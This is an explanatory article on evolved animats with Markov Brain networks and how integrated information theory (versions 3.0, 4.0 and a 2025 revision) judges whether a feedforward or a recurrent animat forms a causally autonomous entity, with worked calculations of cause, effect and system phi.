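# When a small neural network counts as a causally autonomous agent

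## Artificial organisms with evolved neural networks

An animat is a simulated organism with a body in a computer-generated world and a small neural network that connects its sensors and motors. Researchers use animats to study how brains adapt because they can rerun an animat's evolution repeatedly and inspect every part of the resulting network. Larissa Albantakis, Giulio Tononi and their colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison also use them to explore the philosophical question of what separates an agent from a collection of parts that merely behaves like one.

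Albantakis's essay *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) compares two animats that evolved in the same simple world and perform its one task perfectly. In one, the two inner elements of the network send signals to each other. In the other they do not, and no signal returns to an element by way of another element. Their behaviour alone gives no reason to rank one above the other. Both can be described as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but Albantakis points out that this restates the rule the experimenter wrote into the simulation. It leaves open whether the goal exists for anything in the animat itself. She argues that only the animat with feedback between its elements contains a causally autonomous entity, and that the other is a cascade of switches. A causally autonomous entity is, roughly, a set of elements that constrain one another over and above whatever reaches them from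 outside.

Whether either of them is an agent in its own right depends partly on how these networks work and how they came about.

### The animat and its Markov Brain

Both animats come from an earlier experiment by Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*. The animat's body is three units wide, with a sensor at each end and a one-unit blind spot between them. Its network has two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements (elements that are neither sensors nor motors). Every element is either on (1) or off (0). A sensor switches on when a block is directly above it, at any height. The animat moves one unit to the left if only the left motor is on, moves one unit to the right if only the right motor is on, and otherwise stays still.

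At every time step, the program overwrites the sensors with new input and resets the motors after the animat moves. Nothing inside the network can therefore influence the sensors, and the motors cannot influence anything else in the network. Any feedback between elements must be among the hidden elements.

The network is a Markov Brain, a type of evolvable network that Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017) describe in *Markov Brains*. It consists of sparsely connected logic gates, each with its own function. In a conventional layered neural network, by contrast, all nodes usually perform the same kind of calculation and each layer feeds the whole of the next. Each gate in a Markov Brain reads the states of a few elements, looks up the result in its own table and writes that result into other elements. For example, a gate with two inputs and two outputs might switch on one output when both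 inputs are on, and the other when exactly one is. Gates can be probabilistic, but those in the 2014 experiment were all deterministic.

The word "Markov" means that the network's next state depends only on its present state and the new sensor input. The network can still have memory, because an element can preserve its state by repeatedly writing into itself or into another element, as *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) explains.

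Everything such a network can do is described by its transition probability matrix (TPM), which gives the probability of each next state for every current state. In a deterministic network, each row of the TPM has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a list of states and their successors is enough. For example, a deterministic network of two elements, A and B, could be wired so that each element copies itself or so that each copies the other.

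| Present state of A and B | Next state if each copies itself | Next state if each copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Both of these toy networks retain two bits of their past indefinitely. In the self-copying pair, each element holds its own bit and would keep it if the other element disappeared. In the second pair, the elements swap bits at every step, and neither can retain anything without the other. The two animats differ in much the same way, although their gates are more complicated and also receive signals from the sensors.

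An animat with all eight elements has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. The motors don't affect the next state of the hidden elements and motors, which depends only on the two sensors and four hidden elements, so a table of these transitions needs only 2⁶ = 64 rows.

An evolved genome, a string of 1,000 to 20,000 whole numbers from 0 to 255, encodes the gates. The program scans the string for a start marker, 42 followed by 213. The two numbers after the marker set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, up to four of each. The next eight determine which elements it reads from and writes to, and the numbers after that fill in its logic table. Long stretches of the genome may encode nothing.

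A given pair of neighbouring numbers has a 1 in 65,536 chance of forming the marker, so new gates are rare. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), Marstaller, Hintze and Adami put four markers into the first genome to get evolution going. Albantakis and colleagues put in none, so their first animats had no connections. Starting this way took extra generations but kept arbitrary starting connections out of the final networks.

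### The block-catching world

The world is 16 units wide and 36 units high, and the animat sits on the bottom row. In each trial one block falls from the top, moving one unit down and one unit sideways per time step, always in the same direction. A block that leaves on one side reappears on the other, so it travels around the world a little more than twice before it lands. A block counts as caught if it overlaps at least one unit of the animat's body when it reaches the bottom, and as avoided otherwise. The essay's two animats come from a version of the task in which the correct response is to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.

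The task is based on work by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, whose agents had to tell falling circles from falling diamonds. Beer's agents could do this without memory, but Marstaller and colleagues, who used diagonally falling blocks, a 20-by-20 world and a larger animat, reported that their task could be solved only with memory. The table below shows why by listing what the two sensors register as a block passes over a stationary animat. The first digit of each pair is the left sensor and the second is the right.

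| Block | Successive sensor readings |
|---|---|
| Size 1, moving right | 10, 00, 01 |
| Size 1, moving left | 01, 00, 10 |
| Size 3, moving right | 10, 10, 11, 01, 01 |
| Size 3, moving left | 01, 01, 11, 10, 10 |

The reading 11 occurs only with the larger block, so one reading is sometimes enough to identify the block's size. But 10 and 01 occur in every row. An animat with one fixed response to each reading would treat a small block entering from the left exactly like a large one leaving to the left. To infer direction, the network has to combine readings from at least two time steps, so its hidden elements must retain some information about the earlier reading.

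Such a trace can survive in several ways. A chain of hidden elements can delay a signal, but only for as many steps as the chain has links, which is few when only four hidden elements are available. An element can also feed back to itself (a self-loop), or two elements can feed back to each other. In the experiment, no animat with a single hidden element got more than 118 of 128 trials correct, while two hidden elements were enough for a perfect score.

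Albantakis and colleagues also ran harder versions of the task. Blocks of size 1 and 2, for instance, never activate both sensors at once, so the animat needs memory to detect size as well as direction. In the hardest version, it has to catch sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which requires combining information from at least three time steps.

### One generation of evolution

A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, finds good networks. Each generation has 100 animats. The program translates every genome into a Markov Brain and tests the animat in 128 trials, which cover 16 starting positions, two directions and four slots for block size. When only two sizes are used, each fills two slots. An animat's fitness *F* is the fraction of trials in which it correctly caught or avoided the block.

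Selection then works on an exponential score,

*S* = 1.02^(128 × *F*),

so that each additional correct trial raises the score by 2 per cent. The program draws 100 animats for the next generation, with replacement and with a probability proportional to *S*. An animat that gets everything right thus has about 3.6 times the chance of one that gets half the trials right. That is a fairly gentle pressure. The best animat has no guaranteed place in the next generation, and a poor one can get lucky.

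After selection, the genomes mutate before the next round of trials. Each number in a genome has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing to a random value, which means about five changes per copy for a genome of the minimum length. There is also a 2 per cent chance that a stretch of 16 to 512 numbers is deleted, and a 5 per cent chance that such a stretch is copied to another part of the genome.

The researchers carried out 50 independent runs of 60,000 generations each for every version of the task. Because the animats reproduce asexually, each one at the end of a run has a single chain of ancestors, its line of descent, leading back to the unconnected animat of generation zero. The researchers traced one line of descent per run and analysed the network on it every 512 generations. These networks persist only under selection. When the program picks animats at random instead of by fitness, existing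 structures disintegrate within 1,000 generations.

### The two perfect animats

Thirteen of the 50 runs in the version with blocks of size 1 and 3 ended with a perfect animat, and the two types of wiring turned up about equally often. Both animats in Albantakis's essay have two hidden elements between their sensors and motors, and in one animat these elements influence each other.

The essay describes the other network too loosely. Albantakis writes there that its connections are purely feedforward, meaning that signals only move from sensors towards motors. In the 2014 study that the example comes from, she and her colleagues describe the same type of network as feedforward with two self-loops. Each hidden element feeds back to itself, and these loops hold the network's memory.

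This makes the contrast between the two animats narrower than the essay suggests. Both carry information from one moment to the next, and both can respond differently to the same sensor reading depending on what came before. The difference is that each loop in one network is confined to a single element, while a loop in the other runs through two. Anyone who claims that only the second network contains a unified entity has to explain why a self-loop should not count, and much of Albantakis's case depends on that explanation.

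### Why the networks are so small

A network of eight binary elements is small enough to analyze exhaustively, although its size limits what the agent can do. Researchers can put the network into each of its possible states, including those that never arise during the task, and record what happens next. They can also examine every subset of elements and every way of cutting the connections between them. Four hidden elements form only 15 non-empty subsets. The number of network states doubles with each added element, however, and exceeds a billion at 30 elements. Small networks also make it practical to repeat the analysis many times. Analyzing one network every 512 generations on each of 50 lines of descent covers almost 6,000 networks for each version of the task.

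*When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, a large artificial network that plays the board game Go. Even with all of its parameters recorded, there is no principled way to say why it made a particular move. The paper's own animats, which evolved in a slightly modified block-catching world, are small enough for a complete causal analysis, yet their behavior still needs some explaining.

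In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) stresses a further advantage of evolution. In most artificial networks, the designer fixes the architecture beforehand. Independent evolutionary runs produce different architectures that succeed at the same task, so researchers can separate what an agent does from how its network does it. However, a result about eight elements in a world of falling blocks may not hold for larger systems.

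### Integrated information theory

Albantakis bases her verdict on the two animats on integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Tononi first proposed in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory begins with five features that its proponents regard as self-evident in any experience: it exists for its subject, has structure, is specific, is unified and has borders. From each feature they infer a property that a conscious physical system must have. Together, these properties require a set of parts that affect one another in a way that no division into separate parts would preserve, and to a greater degree than any overlapping set. IIT then adds the much stronger claim that consciousness is identical with such a structure. The physical criteria do not depend on that claim, and one can calculate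 whether a network meets them without taking any view on experience. Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, did so for a model of nine proteins that regulate cell division in yeast, because they were interested in autonomy and the origin of life. But the criteria were originally justified by the claims about experience, so anyone who sets experience aside needs another reason to think that they identify agents. Marshall and colleagues take theirs from the biological idea that an autonomous system is an integrated whole that defines and maintains its own borders.

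## Causal constraint and how it differs from correlation

IIT's physical criteria are about parts that affect one another, so applying them to an animat requires a way to tell whether one element affects another. Watching the network is not enough, because two hidden elements that both copy the left sensor will always be in the same state, even though forcing one on or off doesn't change the other. Lombardi and López (2018), in *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, give the example of two television sets that receive the same broadcast. Their states match, but changing one set doesn't affect the other, whereas switching off the transmitter affects both. Lombardi and López argue that "information" in IIT refers to causal links, which interventions like these reveal.

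### What an observer can read off a network

Marstaller and colleagues wanted to know how much an animat's network represents about its world, and they measured this by correlation. They recorded the states of the world, the sensors and the rest of the network while the animat did its task, and from the frequencies of these states they calculated

*R* = H(*E* : *M* | *S*).

Here *E* is the state of the environment, *M* the state of the hidden elements and motors, and *S* the state of the sensors. *R* is the information that *E* and *M* share once *S* is known. It measures, in bits, how much knowing *M* reduces uncertainty about *E* for someone who already knows *S*. (One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) The researchers reduced the environment to four questions with two possible answers each: whether the block is above a sensor, whether it is to the animat's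 left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving.

A camera scores zero because the measure is conditioned on the sensor's state, *S*. The camera may copy more than ten million bits of a scene, but its internal state depends entirely on what its sensor receives, so the stored image adds no information for someone who already knows *S*. An animat's hidden element, however, may still hold an earlier reading that the present sensor state does not reveal. The networks that Marstaller and colleagues evolved carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the world at the current step.

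These networks had ten hidden elements, and *R* rose with fitness over 10,000 generations. At the end of 200 runs, Markov Brains with a higher *R* also tended to be fitter (a rank correlation of 0.55), but conventional neural networks evolved on the same task showed no such relationship. Albantakis reports that *R* reached about 0.6 bits in these larger animats, although the four questions could supply up to four bits. She infers that the task doesn't require much information about categories beyond what the sensors provide. But Marstaller and colleagues plot *R* as an average over all runs, and only 18 of the 200 Markov Brains reached perfect fitness, so the average may understate what a perfect solution needs.

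A more basic problem is that *R* can be high even if nothing in the network responds to the information. Suppose an animat gains a hidden element that copies the left sensor but sends no signals. Because each update takes one time step, this element always holds the sensor's previous reading. That reading helps an observer infer the block's direction, so the element can raise *R*, but the animat moves exactly as before.

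Decoding has the same weakness. A researcher trains a classifier to predict some feature of the world, such as the size of the block, from recorded states of the network. Success shows that the classifier can extract the size, but not that any element of the network does. Both methods also require the researcher to choose the features beforehand, and Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their four questions reflect their own view of what is salient.

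Marstaller and colleagues also describe a test of whether the network uses an element. They force each element on or off and call it inert if fitness doesn't change. This knock-out test would identify the useless copy of the sensor as inert. But it can miss elements that back each other up, because each would look inert when knocked out alone. The test also depends on the score in the experimenter's task. IIT's measures rely on interventions too, but they measure effects inside the network, regardless of how those effects change the score.

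### Cause information and effect information

Albantakis takes her measures from Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which introduced version 3.0 of IIT. They apply to a mechanism, meaning an element or a set of elements whose state constrains the past and future states of the system. For a mechanism in state *m* at time *t*, within a system whose states are *z*, the cause information (*ci*) and effect information (*ei*) are

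*ci* = D( p(*z* at *t*−1 | *m*), p(*z* at *t*−1) )

*ei* = D( p(*z* at *t*+1 | *m*), p(*z* at *t*+1) ).

D is a distance between two probability distributions over the system's past or future states. The first is constrained by the mechanism being in state *m*, and the second is the unconstrained baseline. If the two distributions are the same, the distance is zero and the mechanism constrains nothing.

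The baseline for the past gives every state of the system the same probability. In an animat, this means putting the network into each of its states equally often and recording what follows, or simply giving every row of the TPM the same weight. The baseline for the future comes from feeding random, independent inputs to every element, and it is usually not uniform. For example, an OR gate with two inputs switches on for three of the four input states, so its baseline probability of being on is 75 per cent. Lombardi and López describe both baselines as uniform, which is correct only for the past.

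Oizumi and colleagues then take the smaller of the two values as the mechanism's cause-effect information. The useless copy of the left sensor scores zero because it has a cause in the system but no effect there. A sensor also scores zero, because nothing inside the network can influence it.

### An AND gate worked through

Suppose an element C is on only if its two inputs, A and B, were both on one step earlier. The calculation below measures distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) over all states, where *p* is a state's constrained probability and *q* is its baseline probability. With equal weights, each of the four input states (00, 01, 10 and 11) has a baseline probability of 1/4.

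If C is on, the inputs must have been 11. The probability of that state rises from 1/4 to 1, so the cause information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If C is off, three input states remain possible, each with probability 1/3, so the cause information is log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The gate's on state therefore constrains its past inputs much more than its off state does.

If nobody intervenes, and A and B both copy the same sensor, which is on half the time, the record contains only 00 and 11, in equal numbers. When C is off, the observer can conclude that the inputs were 00, and the same formula gives 1 bit instead of 0.415. When C is on, it also gives 1 bit, instead of 2.

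| Gate reading A and B | State of the gate | Bits with all input states set equally often | Bits when inputs are only observed and always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | On | 2 | 1 |
| AND | Off | 0.415 | 1 |
| OR | On | 0.415 | 1 |
| OR | Off | 2 | 1 |
| Copy of A | On or off | 1 | 1 |

The three gates look identical in the observed record because they differ only on 01 and 10, which never occur. The copying gate's figures match, but the record is still misleading because the gate seems to carry as much information about B as about A, although B has no connection to it. Once someone sets B independently of A, the gate carries no information about B.

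Relying on observation distorts the measurement of effects in the same way. With B set at random, turning A off guarantees that C will be off, which gives 0.415 bits. Turning A on raises the chance that C will be on from 1/4 to 1/2, which gives only 0.208 bits. If A and B always agree, observation gives 1 bit in either case, because B's contribution is attributed to A. In an online exchange with Kadin and other readers of her essay, Albantakis explained more generally that seeing 11 lead to 1 is not enough to identify an AND gate. One also has to know what the gate would do with every other input.

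The figures depend on the choice of distance. IIT 3.0 uses the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more work if more elements differ between them. On that measure the AND gate scores 1 when on and 1/3 when off, so it still scores higher when on, but by a factor of three instead of nearly five. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, object that the theory doesn't single out one distance as the right one.

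### States that the animat never visits

Equal weighting is harder to accept for states that never arise in the animat's life. In the world with blocks of size 1 and 2, the two sensors never read 11, so an AND gate that reads them would always be off, as would a gate that is off for every input. Swapping one for the other would not change the animat's movements in any of the 128 trials, so selection would not favor either gate and chance would determine which evolved. Yet the AND gate in its off state has 0.415 bits of cause information about the sensors, and the other gate has none. An IIT analysis of the hidden elements alone can treat the sensors as background, but the same problem arises if some combination of hidden element states never occurs.

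One reply is that causal claims have always concerned what would happen as well as what does. A fuse protects a house even if the current never surges. Another reply comes from Barrett and Mediano, two critics of IIT, who regard the uniform distribution as the only possible choice for the past because any other would depend on arbitrary information held by an observer. They reject observed frequencies because these could change as soon as the recording stops. The animat illustrates their worry: putting it in a world with blocks of size 3 makes the reading 11 common without changing anything in its network.

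These replies defend both setting A and B independently and giving all their states equal weight. Setting them independently removes the correlation between them, but the AND-gate example doesn't justify the equal weighting. An experimenter could set each input independently but turn it on only as often as it comes on in the animat's life. If that were one time step in ten, the AND gate's on state would carry 6.64 bits and its off state about 0.01.

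The weights can even determine whether one element by itself constrains another. An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If B is on half the time, the gate is equally likely to be on or off whatever A does, so A by itself has no effect information about it. If each input is on one time step in ten, turning A on makes the gate 90 per cent likely to be on, against a baseline of 18 per cent, and A's effect information is 1.79 bits. Under equal weights, IIT would still attribute an effect on the gate to A and B together, but it matters to the theory whether a constraint belongs to one element or to a pair.

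So the case for equal weights depends on the claim that the measure should describe the network apart from any particular world. That claim suits Albantakis's question about what the animat is in itself, but it suits much less well the question of what the animat uses to catch blocks, where the frequencies of the block-catching world seem relevant.

Barrett and Mediano's objections concern systems larger and messier than animats. A uniform distribution does not exist for a quantity without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The calculation also fails if the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at random, while an observer records only whether it is above some threshold. The chance that the number will still be above the threshold at the next step depends on how far above it is now, which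 the observer doesn't record.

In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) raise both problems again for IIT 4.0, the current version. They add that nobody has computed IIT 4.0's measures for a realistic model of any physical system.

Neither problem affects the animats' Markov Brains, because a program fixes what counts as a state. For a neuron, someone has to choose a list of states first, and weighting the states on one list equally does not weight those on another list equally. IIT's rule is to choose the description that gives the most integrated information, but according to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to search for it.

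### Whether information has to be causal to matter

Albantakis holds that information can matter to a system only if the system has a mechanism for it whose state is "a difference that makes a difference" to other mechanisms. A modest version of this claim is hard to deny. The useless copy of the left sensor holds information about the block, but removing it would change nothing else in the animat.

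IIT is stricter, because it requires a mechanism to have both a cause and an effect inside the system. A sensor therefore contributes nothing, even though its state may determine which way the animat moves. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, defend the requirement from IIT's premise that experience exists for itself. They define physical existence as the power to take and make a difference, so they conclude that whatever exists for itself must take and make a difference within itself. Someone who rejects that definition, or who isn't considering experience, could accept the requirement as a test of a system's boundaries without concluding that the sensor's information is irrelevant to the system. Lombardi and López don't establish that it is irrelevant either, since they argue about what "information" means in IIT, not about which kinds of information can matter.

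Causal constraint of this kind also does not refer to blocks. An AND gate that is on specifies that its two inputs were on. Connecting that to a large block overhead requires the relationship between the sensors and the world, which is the kind of relationship that *R* measures. Albantakis accepts this and gives the example of a neuron that fires at pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and none of them contains "Jennifer Aniston". She concludes that any meaning for the system itself must come from how its mechanisms constrain one another.

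Marstaller and colleagues instead tie representation to function, and cite as evidence that *R* rises with fitness. The two approaches could be combined by using *R* to identify the elements whose states carry information about the block's direction, then intervening on those elements to find which ones drive the motors. This would show that the network uses information about direction. Albantakis would still deny that it reveals a goal of the animat's own, but she also wrote that she could not yet say what causal structure would amount to having one.

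## Integration and why feedback matters

The pair whose elements each copy themselves and the pair whose elements copy each other constrain their own past and future equally, but only the second pair needs the connections between its elements to do so. A pair of elements can therefore constrain its own past and future without being one thing.

IIT uses this difference to test whether a set of elements is one system. The analyst cuts connections in the network's current state in every way the theory permits, measures how much constraint each cut destroys, and keeps the result for the cut that matters least. If any cut destroys no constraint, the set is not one system.

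### How IIT 4.0 measures the loss

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of the theory. The theory's measure of whether a system is unified, system phi (*φ*ₛ), comes from *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022).

The analyst starts with a candidate set of elements in its current state *s* and treats everything else as background. When looking for effects, this means holding the outside elements in their current states. The analyst then looks for the one next state that *s* brings about most strongly. The score for a possible next state *e* is its intrinsic effect information,

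*ii*(*s*, *e*) = p(*e* | *s*) × log₂( p(*e* | *s*) / p(*e*) ).

Here p(*e* | *s*) is the probability that *e* follows when someone puts the set into state *s*, and p(*e*) is the equally weighted average of that probability over all starting states. The logarithm measures how far *s* raises the probability of *e* above chance. The factor in front lowers the score if *s* could also lead to other states. This measure is called the intrinsic difference, and its unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit. It replaces the earth mover's distance of IIT 3.0 and resembles the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but considers a single state rather than summing over all states.

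The next state with the highest score is the effect state *e*. The analyst uses a similar formula to find a cause state *c* among the possible previous states. Noise lowers both scores. In one example from *System Integrated Information*, four deterministic elements have 4 ibits of intrinsic information about their cause and 4 about their effect. If one of the elements does what it should only 60 per cent of the time, both figures drop to 1.95.

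Then come the cuts. A partition, *θ*, divides the set into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both. Connections inside a part stay intact. At the end of a severed connection, the receiving element gets random noise, on or off with equal probability, instead of the real signal. The losses of effect and cause information are

*φ*ₑ(*θ*) = p(*e* | *s*) × log₂( p(*e* | *s*) / p_θ(*e* | *s*) )

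*φ*_c(*θ*) = p(*c* | *s*) × log₂( p(*s* | *c*) / p_θ(*s* | *c*) ).

The subscript *θ* marks probabilities after the cut, and p(*c* | *s*) is the probability that *c* came just before *s*. Negative values count as zero. IIT takes the smaller of the two losses as the loss for that cut, because it requires a system both to affect itself and to be affected by itself.

Choosing the smallest loss would favour cuts that sever few connections, such as those that split one element off from a large network. The analyst therefore divides each loss by *N*, the number of connections the cut would sever if every element were connected to every other. Marshall, Grasso and their co-authors prove that *N* is also the largest loss, in ibits, that the cut could cause in any network of binary elements. The cut with the lowest ratio is the minimum partition, and system phi is its undivided loss. If several cuts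 tie, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* takes the one with the largest undivided loss.

### Two networks of two elements

Suppose A and B copy each other, and A is on while B is off. At the next step, A will certainly be off and B on. Averaged over all four starting states, that outcome has a probability of 1/4, so the pair has log₂ 4 = 2 ibits of effect information. It also has 2 ibits of cause information, because only one previous state could have led to the present one.

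Severing the connection from A to B leaves B driven by noise, so B turns on only half the time. The probability of the effect state falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. Severing the connection from B to A causes the same loss. Severing both lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. The losses on the cause side are identical.

Now suppose that B copies A, but A ignores B and turns on or off at random. Again A is on and B is off. B will be on next and A could be either on or off, so there are two possible next states, each with a probability of 1/2 against a baseline of 1/4. Either one gives 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 ibits of effect information, and the cause information is also 0.5. Cutting the connection from A to B destroys all of this information, but cutting from B to A destroys none of it, because B has no effect on A.

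| Connections severed | *N* | Loss when A and B copy each other | Loss divided by *N* | Loss when B copies A and nothing returns | Loss divided by *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The one-way pair has a system phi of zero. For the pair that copy each other, all three cuts tie, so the rule for ties selects the double cut and system phi is 2 ibits. The same rule seems to explain the 1.74 ibits that *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives for a ring of six slightly noisy elements. If each element receives input only from its predecessor, splitting the ring into halves loses about 0.87 ibits when the cut runs one way and about 1.75 when it runs both ways. The ratios are equal, so these cuts tie as well.

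This fits poorly with IIT's reason for looking at the weakest cut, which is that nothing exists more than the least it exists. By that principle one might expect 1 ibit for the pair, since a single cut removes no more than that. However, the tie rule cannot change a result of zero, because a cut that removes 0 ibits has a ratio of zero, and any cut that ties with it must also remove 0 ibits.

### Why a feedforward network scores zero

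Like the one-way pair, every feedforward network of two or more elements can be cut without loss, whatever its gates do. A network is strongly connected if every element can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Any network that isn't strongly connected, including these feedforward ones, can be divided into two parts with no connections from the first to the second. A cut in that direction changes no probability, so the loss is zero. In *PyPhi*, Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) prove the equivalent result for IIT 3.0.

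An animat's sensors and motors have only one-way connections to the rest of the network, so they also fall outside any unified system. This leaves only the hidden elements as candidates.

The result depends on allowing one-way cuts. If the analyst always had to sever both directions at once, the one-way pair would lose 0.5 ibits and count as integrated. Marshall, Grasso and their co-authors defend one-way cuts with the case of a part that receives signals from the rest of a system but sends none back. Cutting both directions makes a difference only because the rest affects that part. Since the part contributes nothing to the state of the rest, they conclude that the system doesn't specify its effect as a whole.

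That is a reasonable account of what it means for parts to determine one another. But the zero for feedforward networks follows from the requirement that every part of a system both affect the rest and be affected by it, not from measurements of the networks. Someone who thinks a one-way chain can be a single agent, perhaps because all its links serve one task, will reject that requirement. The zero also doesn't imply poor performance, since a feedforward network can sometimes do exactly what a recurrent one does.

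### When feedback is not enough

A loop in the wiring makes a positive system phi possible, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose A and B are both AND gates, and each takes input from itself and the other. If both are on, each can stay on only because the other is on too, and system phi is 2 ibits by the same calculation as for the pair that copy each other. If both are off, each stays off because of its own state, whatever the other does. Replacing the other's signal with noise then changes nothing, so system phi is zero. Phi therefore depends on the network's current state as well as its wiring, and the same set of elements can be one system at one moment and not at the next.

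Outside input can have the same effect. Suppose A copies B, and B turns on if either A or a sensor is on. While the sensor is on, B turns on regardless of what A does, so the connection from A to B doesn't affect what happens next and system phi is zero. When the sensor switches off, A affects B again and system phi becomes positive.

Uneven wiring can also leave a recurrent network with very little integration. *System Integrated Information* compares three networks of four moderately noisy elements, with every pair connected in both directions. In a symmetrical network, system phi is 0.34 ibits, about 48 per cent of the intrinsic information. If the elements form two tight pairs with weak links between them, it is 0.15 ibits, or 21 per cent. If three elements are closely linked and the fourth gets its input mostly from itself, it is 0.06 ibits, or 10 per cent. In the last two cases the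 minimum partition runs along the weak links, which the paper calls fault lines.

### Big Phi in the two versions

Albantakis's essay and the animat experiment behind it predate IIT 4.0. In IIT 3.0, which Oizumi and colleagues introduced, big Phi (Φ) measured a system's integration, and the steps came in a different order.

The analyst worked out the network's whole cause-effect structure, which contained a concept for every mechanism with an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect. The analyst then divided the network into two parts, cut the connections from one to the other, and worked out the structure again. Φ was the smallest distance that any such cut produced between the original structure and the new one. In Oizumi and colleagues' example, a network of three logic gates (A, B and C), every combination of elements except A with C specified a concept. The least damaging cut removed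 the connections from A and B to C, and Φ was 1.92.

In IIT 4.0, the analyst first uses system phi, which needs only one cause state and one effect state, to test whether a set is integrated. The analyst then works out the structure of any set that passes. Big Phi is now the sum of the phi values of the distinctions (IIT 4.0's term for concepts) and of the relations between them, which arise where the distinctions' causes or effects concern the same elements in the same states. Calculating it requires no further cut of the whole system.

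A network can therefore be well integrated and still have little structure. The six-element ring has a system phi of 1.74 ibits but only six distinctions, one for each element, and few relations. Another six-element network from the same paper, a lattice of specialised units, has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations, and a big Phi of 11,452 ibits. A Φ value from a study using IIT 3.0 isn't comparable with either of these IIT 4.0 values.

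### Elements that feed back to themselves

Under both versions of IIT, the two self-looping elements of the essay's "feedforward" animat cannot form a unit, because a partition severs connections between parts, while a self-loop begins and ends in the same part. Two elements that copy themselves have 2 ibits of intrinsic information, the same as two that copy each other, but cutting between them changes nothing, so the pair's system phi is zero.

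Versions of the theory differ on whether a single element can be an entity by itself. In the 2014 animat study, a single element could not be a complex, the theory's term for a unified entity, because it could not be partitioned. A self-loop gave the element memory but no Φ. By that rule, the feedforward animat contained no complex, which is the basis for Albantakis's description of it in the essay.

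IIT 4.0 allows complexes of one element, called monads. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* includes a six-element network that breaks up into one complex of two elements and four monads. In a network from *System Integrated Information*, a monad has the highest system phi. This single element, which has a strong self-loop, has 0.49 ibits, while a cluster of five interconnected elements has 0.12.

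Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) explain in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* that a single element cannot be reduced to parts because it has none, so all of its intrinsic information counts as integrated. In practice, this gives the same number as replacing the self-loop with noise and measuring the loss. An element that reliably copies itself has log₂ 2 = 1 ibit.

Under IIT 4.0, two elements that copy each other form one complex with 2 ibits, and two that copy themselves form two complexes with 1 ibit each. The essay's feedforward animat may well contain complexes too, but they could depend on the sensors' states, because its hidden elements also read the sensors. Suppose a hidden element turns on if either it or the left sensor was on. While the sensor is off, the element's present state determines its next one, and its system phi is positive. When the sensor is on, the element will turn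 on regardless of its present state, and its system phi is zero. The complex would disappear whenever a block passed over that sensor and return afterwards. Finding out whether this happens in the actual animat would require running the IIT 4.0 calculation on its gates.

This weakens the contrast in the essay. Albantakis can still say that only the recurrent animat contains a unified entity of more than one element, and that causal autonomy requires multiple elements that constrain one another. But if being a complex makes something exist for itself, as IIT holds, a self-looping element meets that standard as fully as a recurrent pair.

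A pair of units that copy each other has little more structure than a monad. The monad has one distinction, and the pair has two with no relation between them, because A's cause and effect both concern B while B's both concern A. If the monad has too little structure to matter, the pair may as well. Evolved animats have more varied gates, so their structures may be richer, but the advantage of recurrence would then be a matter of degree.

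### A revision that requires some randomness

The 2025 paper also changes system phi in a way that affects both animats. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi consider an element that always copies its own state and is currently on. An experimenter can turn it off, and it will then stay off, but without intervention it will always be on. They argue that the element has no alternatives of its own, so it cannot make a difference to itself.

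They therefore add a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, which on the effect side is −log₂ p(*e* | *s*). System phi cannot exceed it. If the next state is certain, p(*e* | *s*) is 1, so differentiation and system phi are both zero. System phi is also zero for a completely random element, because its present state favours no particular outcome. For an element that copies its own state with some chance of error, system phi peaks at 0.427 ibits when the copy succeeds 74.4 per cent of the time.

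Because the 2014 animats have only deterministic gates, every set of elements in each animat has a system phi of zero under the revised measure, including the recurrent pair in the essay. The contrast returns if the elements occasionally fail. When copying succeeds 90 per cent of the time, two elements that copy each other have a system phi of 0.30 ibits as a pair, and two that copy themselves have 0.15 ibits each.

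| Measure | Two elements that copy each other | Two elements that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| IIT 3.0, as the 2014 animat study applied it | One complex | No complex |
| IIT 4.0 | One complex, 2 ibits | Two complexes, 1 ibit each |
| 2025 revision, no errors | No complex | No complex |
| 2025 revision, copies succeed 90% of the time | One complex, 0.30 ibits | Two complexes, 0.15 ibits each |

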